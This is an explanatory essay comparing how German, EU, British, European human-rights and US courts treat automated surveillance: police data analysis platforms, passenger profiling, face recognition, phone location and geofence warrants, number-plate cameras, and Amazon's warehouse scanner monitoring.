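Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers in three rounds. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, especially when workers felt that it took their behaviour out of context. The survey did not compare software with human supervisors, and workers who already distrusted a platform may have noticed its monitoring more.

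Machines can also make people feel watched when nobody is watching. Calo (2015) argues that humanlike interfaces can discourage curiosity and change what users search for, because merely believing that someone is present puts people on alert. That may apply to a chatbot that talks like a person, but not to a hidden program.

### Secret, accurate and harmless monitoring

Suppose an intelligence agency's program secretly scans every message a woman sends her sister for a year. It correctly classifies her as of no interest and deletes the messages. No officer reads them, and the agency keeps no profile of her. She never finds out or changes what she writes, and nobody embarrasses her.

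Defenders of the liberty theory can object that the agency used a power over her that nobody had checked. But if a judge had approved the program and inspectors had made sure that it deleted everything, little of that objection would remain.

Benn's theory best explains why she might still have a complaint. She chose her words for one reader, and the agency added a second for its own purposes and deliberately kept this from her. The disrespect comes from the officials who installed the program, so it does not matter that the program itself feels nothing. The theory also explains why a more capable program makes the wrong more serious. A spam filter hardly changes her situation, and she probably knows about it. If a program can work out that her marriage is failing and tell an official, she would want to know about it before she wrote.

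A critic can ask how watching someone wrongs her if her life goes exactly as it would have otherwise. Pressly raises the same puzzle about a hacker whom nobody detects, and calls the case "foul and no harm". He suggests the answer may involve the gap between who we think we are and who others think we are. That works for a human hacker, who forms an opinion of the victim, but less well for a program that forgets her. Defenders of Benn have to accept that someone can be wronged without being worse off. Most people would say the same about a friend who reads their diary and keeps quiet. But this leaves open how much the wrong should count against a real chance of preventing an attack.

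Deception can also be justified. A detective who secretly watches a suspected kidnapper disregards the suspect's view of the situation, but few people would object. If all secret watching violated dignity in the German sense, no benefit could justify what the detective does. Benn's objection to secret monitoring is more plausible if sufficiently strong reasons can outweigh it.

The government could also announce that its programs read everyone's messages. The woman could then no longer complain of deception. She might still object that she wrote less freely to her sister, or that the state was cataloguing her life, but those objections would need a different argument from Benn's.

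## Police data analysis and passenger profiling

A witness to a car accident may give the police her name and address, which they have good reason to record. Years later, software could combine this record with phone data and other people's case files and flag her as a possible gang member. Courts in Germany and the EU have limited what authorities may do with data they already hold, but have rarely banned a method outright.

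### The Census judgment

West Germany planned a national census for 1983. The census law required people to state, among other things, their religion, main source of income, rent and means of travelling to work, and set a fine for refusing. Several groups of citizens challenged the law. On 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide, in principle, who may know their personal data and what happens to it.

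In the microcensus case, the court had asked how private the holiday questions were. It now thought this was not enough, because computers could link any answer to other records. It concluded that no data is insignificant once computers process it. For example, a tenant's rent reveals little by itself, but an official who compares it with the tenant's declared income may suspect that someone else is paying.

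The court also wanted to prevent the state from reducing a person to a "mere information object", a phrase that recalls the object formula. It still found the census compatible with dignity, because nobody could compile personality profiles from the answers alone. It would have judged differently if the state could have linked the answers to other authorities' files or had given everyone a single identifier for that purpose, as the French government had planned to do with SAFARI.

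The court therefore upheld most of the law but required extra safeguards, such as telling people their rights in writing, deleting names as early as possible, and not sending census-takers to their own neighbourhoods. It struck down the clauses that let municipalities correct their registers of residents with census answers, and those that let ministries and municipalities receive individual answers without names. The law forbade officials to use the register corrections against the person concerned, but registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so nobody could foresee where an answer would end up.

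Informational self-determination gives weaker protection than the guarantee of dignity, because the legislature may limit it for an overriding public interest through a clear and proportionate statute. Except for statistics, the statute must also specify in advance what the data will be used for, and authorities may not stockpile identifiable data for undefined purposes. This rule creates difficulties for police software, which is useful mainly because it combines files that officers collected for different reasons.

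### The police case for Hesse's platform

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir and named its version hessenDATA. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) reports that 2,099 people had access to the platform in December 2022, and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these they were trying to avert an existing danger, and in the other 12,000 to prevent crimes as a precaution.

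The platform drew automatically on three police databases. One covered almost all police business, including traffic accidents, and named witnesses and people who had reported crimes. The police could also analyse the contents of seized phones and the results of "radio cell queries", which list the phones that connected to a particular mast. A single query produces about 100,000 pieces of data. At the hearing, Hesse's interior ministry said nobody in the case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had recorded something about them.

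The state government argued that officers dealing with terrorism and organised crime face ever more data in ever more formats, and that they could easily miss a connection if they searched each database separately, especially under time pressure. When introducing the law, it had also cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007. The police did not identify the group until 2011, and the case exposed serious problems with the flow of information.

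The court largely accepted this. It held that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, that the software helped achieve it, and that no milder method would work as well. It acknowledged that automation could help prevent discrimination but could also make it worse. The court also counted it in the police's favour that the software finishes a comparison within seconds and that people who do not match face no further action.

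### How the court measured severity

The court still had to decide whether the harm outweighed the benefit, and it first considered where the data came from. The police may generally reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests as when they collected it. For a new purpose, the court asks whether they would be allowed to collect the data again by a similarly intrusive method. If officers tapped a phone to investigate a murder, they may not use the recordings to prevent shoplifting, because no court would let them tap a phone for that.

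Judges developed these rules when officers read and compared the files themselves and could learn only what they had time to find. Software removes that limit and can reconstruct someone's movements and relationships, or raise a suspicion that no single file contained. The court therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference with the rights of everyone whose data it includes, one that needs its own justification.

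The severity of this interference depends mainly on four things:

- **Data:** how much the police include, where it comes from, and whether it covers people who have given no cause for suspicion.
- **Method:** a search for a known name is milder than a search for statistical oddities, and a map of dangerous places is milder than a danger score for a person.
- **Errors:** how often the software is wrong, and how likely it is to discriminate.
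- **Traceability:** whether anyone can follow how the software made a connection, since otherwise neither a judge nor a data protection officer can find its mistakes.

The Federal Constitutional Court was most concerned about self-learning systems, because they can revise the profiles they search for until nobody understands the results. The police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. The court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), summarizes the resulting requirements as a scale.

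| Severity of the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold where a particularly weighty interest is at stake |
| No more revealing than slow manual work, or concerned only with places | Compliance with the rules on reusing data |

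To establish an identifiable danger, the police need specific facts that show what kind of incident may happen in the foreseeable future and roughly who will be involved. Knowing that two named men have bought explosives and photographed a railway station would probably be enough, but knowing from experience that terrorists like to attack stations would not.

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg fell well short of this. They allowed the police to analyse almost any data by almost any method in "justified individual cases", when necessary to prevent any of a long list of crimes. Hesse explained that its officers were stricter in practice, because they first had to suspect that someone had already committed such a crime and have a reason to expect similar ones. But the officers also assumed that offenders in certain fields of crime would always reoffend, and they routinely treated all the data on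 the platform as suitable.

The court judged the laws by what they permitted, not by what the police were doing or what current technology could do. This is sensible for software, because a supplier can add a self-learning feature in an update without any change in the law. The court declared void Hamburg's provision, which the police had never used. It gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own provision and imposed stricter conditions on its use in the meantime. The power to avert existing dangers remained in force in both states because the complainants had not made an admissible case against it.

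### Two invented systems

Suppose a detective has evidence that a named man is planning to attack a former colleague. She enters his name into a tool that searches three police databases, leaves out phone data and the records of witnesses and victims, and shows the source of each match. She could have found the same entries by hand in a day or two. The court would probably place this tool in the bottom row of the table.

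The tool becomes more intrusive if it also follows the man's connections. If each person in the files is linked to 50 others and the links do not overlap, one step reaches 50 people, two reach 2,500 and three reach 125,000. A three-step analysis is hardly a search for one suspect any more. The court therefore regards a fixed limit on the number of automatic steps as one way to make an analysis less serious. A tool that takes a single step might belong in the middle row.

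Suppose that every night, self-learning software goes through all the case files, two years of radio cell data and the contents of seized phones. It looks for anything unusual, without a search term, and gives each person it flags a danger score. Most of the people in the data have done nothing to attract suspicion, and officers cannot work out why a score is high.

This system has nearly every feature that the court considered aggravating, so the police would need an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. A routine nightly search cannot meet that condition, because its purpose is to find dangers nobody knows about yet. Even a specific threat to a station might not justify it, since the police must be able to direct such a measure mainly at the people they suspect.

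The court's scale permits a narrower search even when the police do not yet suspect the culprits, though they could object that the court has ruled out the software where they need it most. Nobody had suspected the NSU, but the group shot nine of its victims with the same pistol, so officers could have looked for people whose names appeared in files from several of the cities where the murders took place. Such a search starts from known facts and a threat to life. A law could allow it on a lower threshold if it restricted the data and methods and expressly excluded self-learning systems.

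It is harder to predict how the court would classify systems between these extremes. Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, criticises the balancing test as ambiguous. The court explained what makes an analysis more or less serious, but not how much each factor counts. A legislature that excludes phone data but allows three steps may have to wait years to learn whether the court considers that restriction enough.

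### New laws and pending complaints

The judgment led to more police data analysis laws. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of legislation at state and federal level. It also points out that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of the security authorities, the court had likewise demanded improvements without rejecting the power altogether. A legislature can therefore expect to get most of what it wants if it drafts the law carefully enough.

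Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the options the court offered them, above all the choice of which databases to include. Pfeffer (2026) calls the power proposed in a Lower Saxony bill extremely intrusive.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further than the court. He argues that the police seriously interfere with people's rights as soon as they merge the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, even before running any analysis. He considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither time limits nor minimum conditions for storing data in the pool. Hesse told the court in 2022 that its platform regularly synchronised with the original databases, so that records disappeared from both when their retention period ended. If this works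 reliably, it answers part of the objection, but Hesse could change the practice without a vote because the law does not require it.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that brings test cases, was behind the complaints that led to the 2023 judgment, and it has lodged three others. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* gives their status:

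| State | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | October 2022 | The court declined to hear it in February 2026 |
| Hesse (law as amended in 2023) | June 2024 | Pending |
| Bavaria | July 2025 | Pending |

North Rhine-Westphalia changed its law on 2 December 2025, two months before the court declined to hear the complaint. The amendment, Land Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Achtes Gesetz zur Änderung des Polizeigesetzes des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2025), redefined which crimes count as serious and added a clause on reusing police data to develop software. The change may explain the refusal, since the complaint was about the old version. The refusal does not mean the court has approved the new law. The state's police may still use Gotham.

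The court could use the Hesse complaint to clarify how much a legislature may leave to the police. GFF argues that the new law leaves the police to write essential rules. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers that the court also heard in 2022, submitted a statement in March 2026. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) discusses vague rules, the difficulty of auditing the software and avoidable dependence on suppliers. In Bavaria, according to GFF, the police used their version of Gotham for at least a year without any legal basis. Neither case had led to a reported ruling by early December 2026.

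The federal government wants similar powers. On 29 April 2026 it proposed several bills on automated data analysis, biometric searches of the internet and the training of AI models with personal data, according to a later Bundestag paper. One of them, on the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, describes automated analysis as a central building block of police work (Bundestag printed paper 21/6132). Another, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would allow analysis across separate criminal proceedings. The Constitutional Court had noted that Hesse's police could not use their data analysis power to prosecute crimes already committed, and this bill would fill that gap.

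GFF's *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V* (2026) called most of a draft of the criminal procedure bill unconstitutional. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) complains that the bills for the federal police forces do nothing to stop officers from searching all the data, and leave open how they will ensure human control, prevent discrimination and give people an effective remedy. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a notice of 20 October, still refers to these as planned powers.

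EU law may fill some of these gaps. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) expects that these tools will usually count as high-risk under the AI Act, which would require the authorities to arrange human oversight. But the EU has postponed those obligations until December 2027.

### The passenger data judgment

The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about self-learning systems. A 2016 directive requires airlines to give national authorities data about passengers on flights into and out of the EU, such as their route, contact details, luggage, method of payment and travel companions. A special unit in each country compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" that describe a suspicious booking. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred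 the case to the Court of Justice.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022, the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Governments may use the system only against terrorism and serious crimes with some objective link to air travel. They may include every flight within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat. After six months, they may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

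The court also held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why the program picked out a passenger. In that case, an official could not properly check the match, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

The German court cited this passage eight months later but did not go as far, because it allows self-learning systems with special safeguards. The difference is partly due to the directive's reference to pre-determined criteria, which the Basic Law does not mention. It is less clear how the CJEU would rule on a model that learns from old bookings and then stays unchanged, like the French housing office's, because officials might still be unable to explain its matches.

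The directive requires a person to review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police, and it prohibits the police from taking a decision that seriously harms a passenger on the basis of the automated result alone. The CJEU added that reviewers need clear and objective criteria and that their conclusion takes precedence over the automated result. Unlike the review that a loan applicant can request under Article 22, this review happens before the harm and without a request, which is essential because passengers do not know that the program has flagged them.

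### Why most matches can be false

The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the automated systems had identified. When a system looks for something very rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false matches than correct ones, so the rejections do not necessarily mean that the software was badly made.

Suppose 100 out of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and the software flags 90% of them and 0.5% of everyone else.

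| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved in serious crime | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not involved | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The software classifies 99.5% of all passengers correctly, but only 90 of the 5,090 people it flags are involved in crime, so about 98% of its matches are false. The share of matches that are correct is *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of passengers who are involved, *s* is the share of them that the software flags, and *f* is the share of innocent passengers it flags. For half of the matches to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false match for every 11,000 innocent passengers.

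The police could fairly reply that such software is still useful, because a flagged passenger has about a 1 in 57 chance of being involved in serious crime, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a passenger chosen at random. A flag is therefore a good reason for an official to look at a booking, but a very poor reason to arrest somebody.

Human review is also more promising here than it was for loans. A reviewer can easily do more harm than good when the machine is usually right, but almost all of these matches are wrong. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10% of the correct matches, they pass 331 names to the police, of which 81 are correct. The share of correct matches rises from under 2% to about 24%.

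Reviewing the 5,090 matches would take almost 850 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers would also see about 55 false matches for every correct one, and might lose concentration and start to clear people without reading the file. Clearing every match would be the right decision 98% of the time, but it would miss everyone the system was meant to find.

Even after careful review, three out of four people on the list are innocent. The German detectives' association BDK (2026), which supports the wider use of digital tools, says officers must always verify a biometric match by other means and should not treat it as direct evidence. The police would have to treat these 331 names the same way.

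## Face recognition, location tracking and the monitoring of workers

The German and EU rulings on police software concerned records that authorities already held. Other courts have considered an earlier step, when a camera identifies a face in a crowd or the police ask a company where someone's phone was. These courts have seldom objected to the technology itself. European judges mostly ask whether clear rules govern its use and whether the purpose is serious enough, while American judges ask whether the police needed a warrant.

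### Face recognition in Cardiff

Live face recognition compares the faces of people who pass a camera with those on a watchlist. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, an officer looks at both pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the list but also causes more false alarms.

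South Wales Police used a face recognition system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he came within ten feet of a police van in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 without seeing any sign about the cameras. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), one of that day's watchlists contained 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. Bridges was not on any watchlist, so the software would have deleted its scan of his face at once.

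Bridges relied on the European Convention's right to private life, which a state may interfere with only in accordance with the law and in a proportionate way. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020) explains that the interference was not in accordance with the law, because no clear guidance told officers where they could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks properly or to make reasonable enquiries about racial and sex bias. It had a duty to make those enquiries even though the judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased.

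Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the impact on him minor, and they refused to multiply that impact by the number of other people scanned. That refusal is hard to accept for a measure that works by checking everyone. If the impact of each scan is almost nothing and the impacts are never added together, scanning a million people is no harder to justify than scanning one. The German court, by contrast, treats a measure as more serious when it covers many people who have given no cause for suspicion. The British ruling left the police free to continue once they had written clearer rules and done the missing checks.

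### A protester on the Moscow underground

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police officers found pictures of him on Telegram and identified him within two days. They arrested him at a station later that week and, he said, told him that face recognition cameras had located him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283). Solo demonstrations in Russia need no advance notice unless the demonstrator uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

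In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition to find Glukhin. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record its use, but nothing else explained how they found him so fast, and the government did not deny it. The ruling helps people who suspect secret monitoring, because a government cannot defeat their complaint simply by keeping no records.

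The court had strong doubts about the Russian law, which let the police process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings. But it decided the case on whether the measure was "necessary in a democratic society". It considered face recognition particularly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for live use. The pictures also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which deserve extra protection. Yet the state was pursuing only a minor offence by a peaceful man who had obstructed nobody. The court added that such methods could deter others from protesting, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

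In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges expressly declined to say whether police face recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as allowing it when there are detailed rules and adequate safeguards. On that reading, a government with such a law could still use face recognition to look for a murderer. The ruling could do little for people in Moscow, which by then had more than 220,000 cameras, because Russia had left the Convention in September 2022 and had stopped answering the court's letters.

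### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Bridges and Glukhin had to go to court after the event. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices in advance, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The table lists five of its bans that concern surveillance or profiling. Article 5 also bans using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

| Banned practice | Limits and exceptions |
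|---|---|
| Social scoring, which rates people over time by their behaviour or personality | The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Software may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
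| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None, but the ban does not cover targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Searches for specific victims and missing people, specific and imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

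A housing office would probably be engaged in social scoring if it refused a family a flat because the parents had paid library fines late. A lender that scores applicants on their repayment records is not, because the data and the decision both concern credit. The ban on crime prediction contains the word "solely", which has caused much trouble in Article 22 of the GDPR. A police force could try to avoid the ban by adding one old arrest to a personality profile, and a court would then have to decide whether the arrest had any real bearing on the prediction.

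Before using live identification, the police need a national law that permits it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. Under these rules, no EU police force could have searched live camera feeds for Glukhin, because his offence was far too minor. Identifying him from his Telegram picture, however, would have been a later search rather than live identification. The Act treats later searches as high-risk, so its rules on them do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a protester would have to rely on data protection law and the *Glukhin* judgment.

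The 2026 amendments to the Act changed Article 5 more in another area. According to Digital Watch, the compromise text adds bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Companies that break Article 5 have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover since August 2025. Regulators had already punished face scraping under the GDPR. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The American company, which had collected more than 30 billion photos from the internet, has no office in the EU and called the fine unenforceable. The new ban and its larger fines do not make it easier to collect from companies with no office in the EU.

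### Phone records in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that the police conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even if they never enter anyone's property. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge or magistrate issues if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If a court decides that the police did not conduct a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require them to give a reason for what they did.

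For decades the court also held that people lose this protection for information they hand to someone else, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to extend this "third-party doctrine" to phone location. Police investigating robberies at electronics shops had obtained phone company records, without a warrant, that placed a suspect near the robberies when they happened. The court held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. It also reasoned that people don't really "share" their location with a phone company, since a phone is almost indispensable and produces the records automatically.

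After *Carpenter*, the police could still get location records with a warrant, or without one in an emergency. The court also said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

### When lawful observations add up

A police officer may watch anyone in the street without a warrant, but following someone's public movements for weeks could be a search. The usual explanation, often called the mosaic theory, is that many observations together can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An officer who sees a woman's car outside a hospital once learns very little. If the car is there every Tuesday for three months and then outside the office of a lawyer who writes wills, the officer can guess that she is seriously ill.

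Such surveillance used to be too expensive to be common. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Two officers following it round the clock would have worked a combined 1,344 hours. The justices based their decision on the police's trespass in attaching the device, but five of them also thought that tracking for this long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

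For six months in 2020, a contractor working for Baltimore flew planes that photographed about 90% of the city every second in daylight. Each person appeared as a single dot, too small to recognise. When someone reported a shooting or an armed robbery, analysts traced the dots that had left the scene and compared their tracks with records from street cameras and number-plate readers. The contractor kept the images for 45 days.

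In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, ruled against the programme by eight votes to seven. The city had argued that the dots were anonymous and that the planes lost track of them every night. The majority answered that people sleep at home and mostly return to the same places, so an analyst can easily identify the person behind a dot that leaves a particular house each morning, and can pick up the dot again the next day. The flights had already ended, but the ruling made it unlawful to gather and consult such a record without a warrant. It did not prohibit ordinary cameras or short aerial surveillance of one place.

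The mosaic theory is hard to apply because nobody knows how much information police can gather before they need a warrant. An officer who may look at one photograph without a warrant but not at ten thousand has to guess where the limit is. The Fourth Circuit partly avoided this problem by looking at what the database made possible instead of counting the images an analyst opened.

### Location searches after *Chatrie*

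The Supreme Court has now gone further for phones. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant ordering Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery.

Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users over one hour. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Such warrants had become routine. Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

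UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) identifies the main question as whether *Carpenter*, which concerned days or months of data, also covers a few hours. On 29 June, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that it does. The court reasoned that even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political office. It also saw no reason to wait until an intrusion "goes too far", especially when the police can choose any two hours from a record of everything. Google's data was also more revealing than the phone company's records in *Carpenter*. It located a phone to within about 20 metres, on average 720 times a day, compared with 101 times for those records.

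The government argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data by turning on Google's Location History. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned Android phone owners that their devices might not "work correctly" without it. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he thought Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

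Chatrie may still lose. The police had a warrant, and the justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether it was specific enough and whether there was probable cause at each of the three steps. Both questions are serious, because at least 16 of the 19 users were connected to the robbery only by being nearby, and the circle included a church next door. Even if the warrant was invalid, a court may admit the evidence, as the trial judge did, because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

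### Number-plate cameras

Two drivers sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over a network of more than 170 cameras that read number plates. The cameras had recorded the car of one driver, Lee Schmidt, 526 times in about four months. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city because the cameras did not capture enough to reveal all of the drivers' movements.

*Chatrie* gives opponents of the cameras a new argument, since the Supreme Court no longer requires a long record before it finds a search. The city can reasonably reply that drivers must display their plates to everyone and that Schmidt's car was recorded about four times a day, not 720. But that reply weakens as the city adds cameras, and a judge who accepts it today may have to reconsider once the network has doubled.

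In December 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that an automatic licence plate check interferes with the rights of every driver it covers, even if the system finds no match and deletes the plate number immediately. The police may still carry out such checks, but they need a sufficient reason and a law that limits them.

### Limits that companies set

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* came too late to affect most requests to Google. Almost a year earlier, in July 2025, the company had moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Google could reverse that change without anyone's permission.

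AI suppliers can also refuse particular uses. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allow all lawful uses of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that the company would not permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. The two statements do not directly conflict, because Amodei was worried about surveillance that existing law allows. His argument applies the mosaic theory to data that the government can buy without a warrant.

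### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Companies also watch their own staff. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they handle. In December 2023 the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly because of three indicators calculated from the scans. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), they showed when a worker:

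- scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which Amazon called "Stow Machine Gun";
- left the scanner idle for ten minutes or more;
- interrupted scanning for between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to monitor its stock closely. But it thought that workers might have to justify every pause, and that this kept them under continuous pressure.

On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held all three indicators lawful. Under the GDPR, a company may process data for its legitimate interests if it does not go beyond what is necessary or intrude too far on people's rights. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the judges saw the first indicator as a way to find misplaced items, not to make people work faster. They also found that the third operated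 only just before and after scheduled breaks. If so, a worker who stopped for three minutes in the middle of the morning would trigger none of the indicators. As the CNIL described them, the second and third together would have caught almost every pause longer than a minute, so much of the disagreement between the court and the CNIL was about what the system did.

The court still upheld a fine of €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Overview of the months of December 2025 and January*, a digest of European rulings, explains that Amazon had broken the rule against keeping more data than necessary by storing all the indicators for 31 days. A worker who scanned an item every ten seconds for seven hours would produce about 2,500 scans a day, and more than 50,000 in a month with 21 shifts. A supervisor does not need all of them to help someone who is struggling that morning. The CNIL had suggested weekly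 totals for appraisals and training.

The ruling therefore lets an employer measure work to the second, provided that it has a good reason and does not keep all the data. Amazon is allowed to use a scanner to record that a worker has stopped for ten minutes, but the AI Act prohibits using a camera to infer from the worker's face that they are bored. That seems right if the aim is to protect a person's inner life, but the worker may care more about the scanner, because it can affect their appraisal.

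### Dignity, private life and reasonable expectations

The constitutional and human-rights rules differ in how easily surveillance triggers them and in what happens next.

| | What triggers a limit | What the authority must then have |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, dignity | Treating a person as a mere object | Nothing can justify it |
| Germany, informational self-determination | Collecting or using personal data | A clear and proportionate law |
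| European Convention | Interfering with private life, which includes keeping a systematic record of what someone does in public | A legal basis, a legitimate aim and necessity |
| United States | Intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy, or on property | Usually a warrant |

Suppose a woman on her way to a clinic walks past a police camera that checks her face against a watchlist and then deletes the image. A German court would probably treat this as an interference with her rights, as it does with number plate checks. A British court would call it a minor interference. An American court would probably find no search, so the police would need no justification under the Fourth Amendment. If the police stored every sighting of her for a year and then looked her up, all three courts would probably demand a justification. The American court might well be the strictest, because it would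 require a judge's approval in advance. The US Supreme Court has not yet decided such a case involving face recognition.

A well-known weakness of a test based on expectations is that if the police track everyone for long enough, people will stop expecting privacy, and tracking will no longer count as a search. The majority in *Chatrie* tried to prevent this by asking what people could keep from the government before the technology existed. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights treated expectations as significant but not always conclusive. According to the dignity theories of privacy, disrespectful surveillance remains disrespectful even after people get used to it.

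But these decisions relied little on dignity. Glukhin won because the state had too weak a reason to look for him, and Amazon lost because it kept data for too long. A person's protection also depends on which law applies. The GDPR binds private employers, so the CNIL could fine Amazon. An American warehouse worker could not rely on *Chatrie* to challenge the same scanner, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government.
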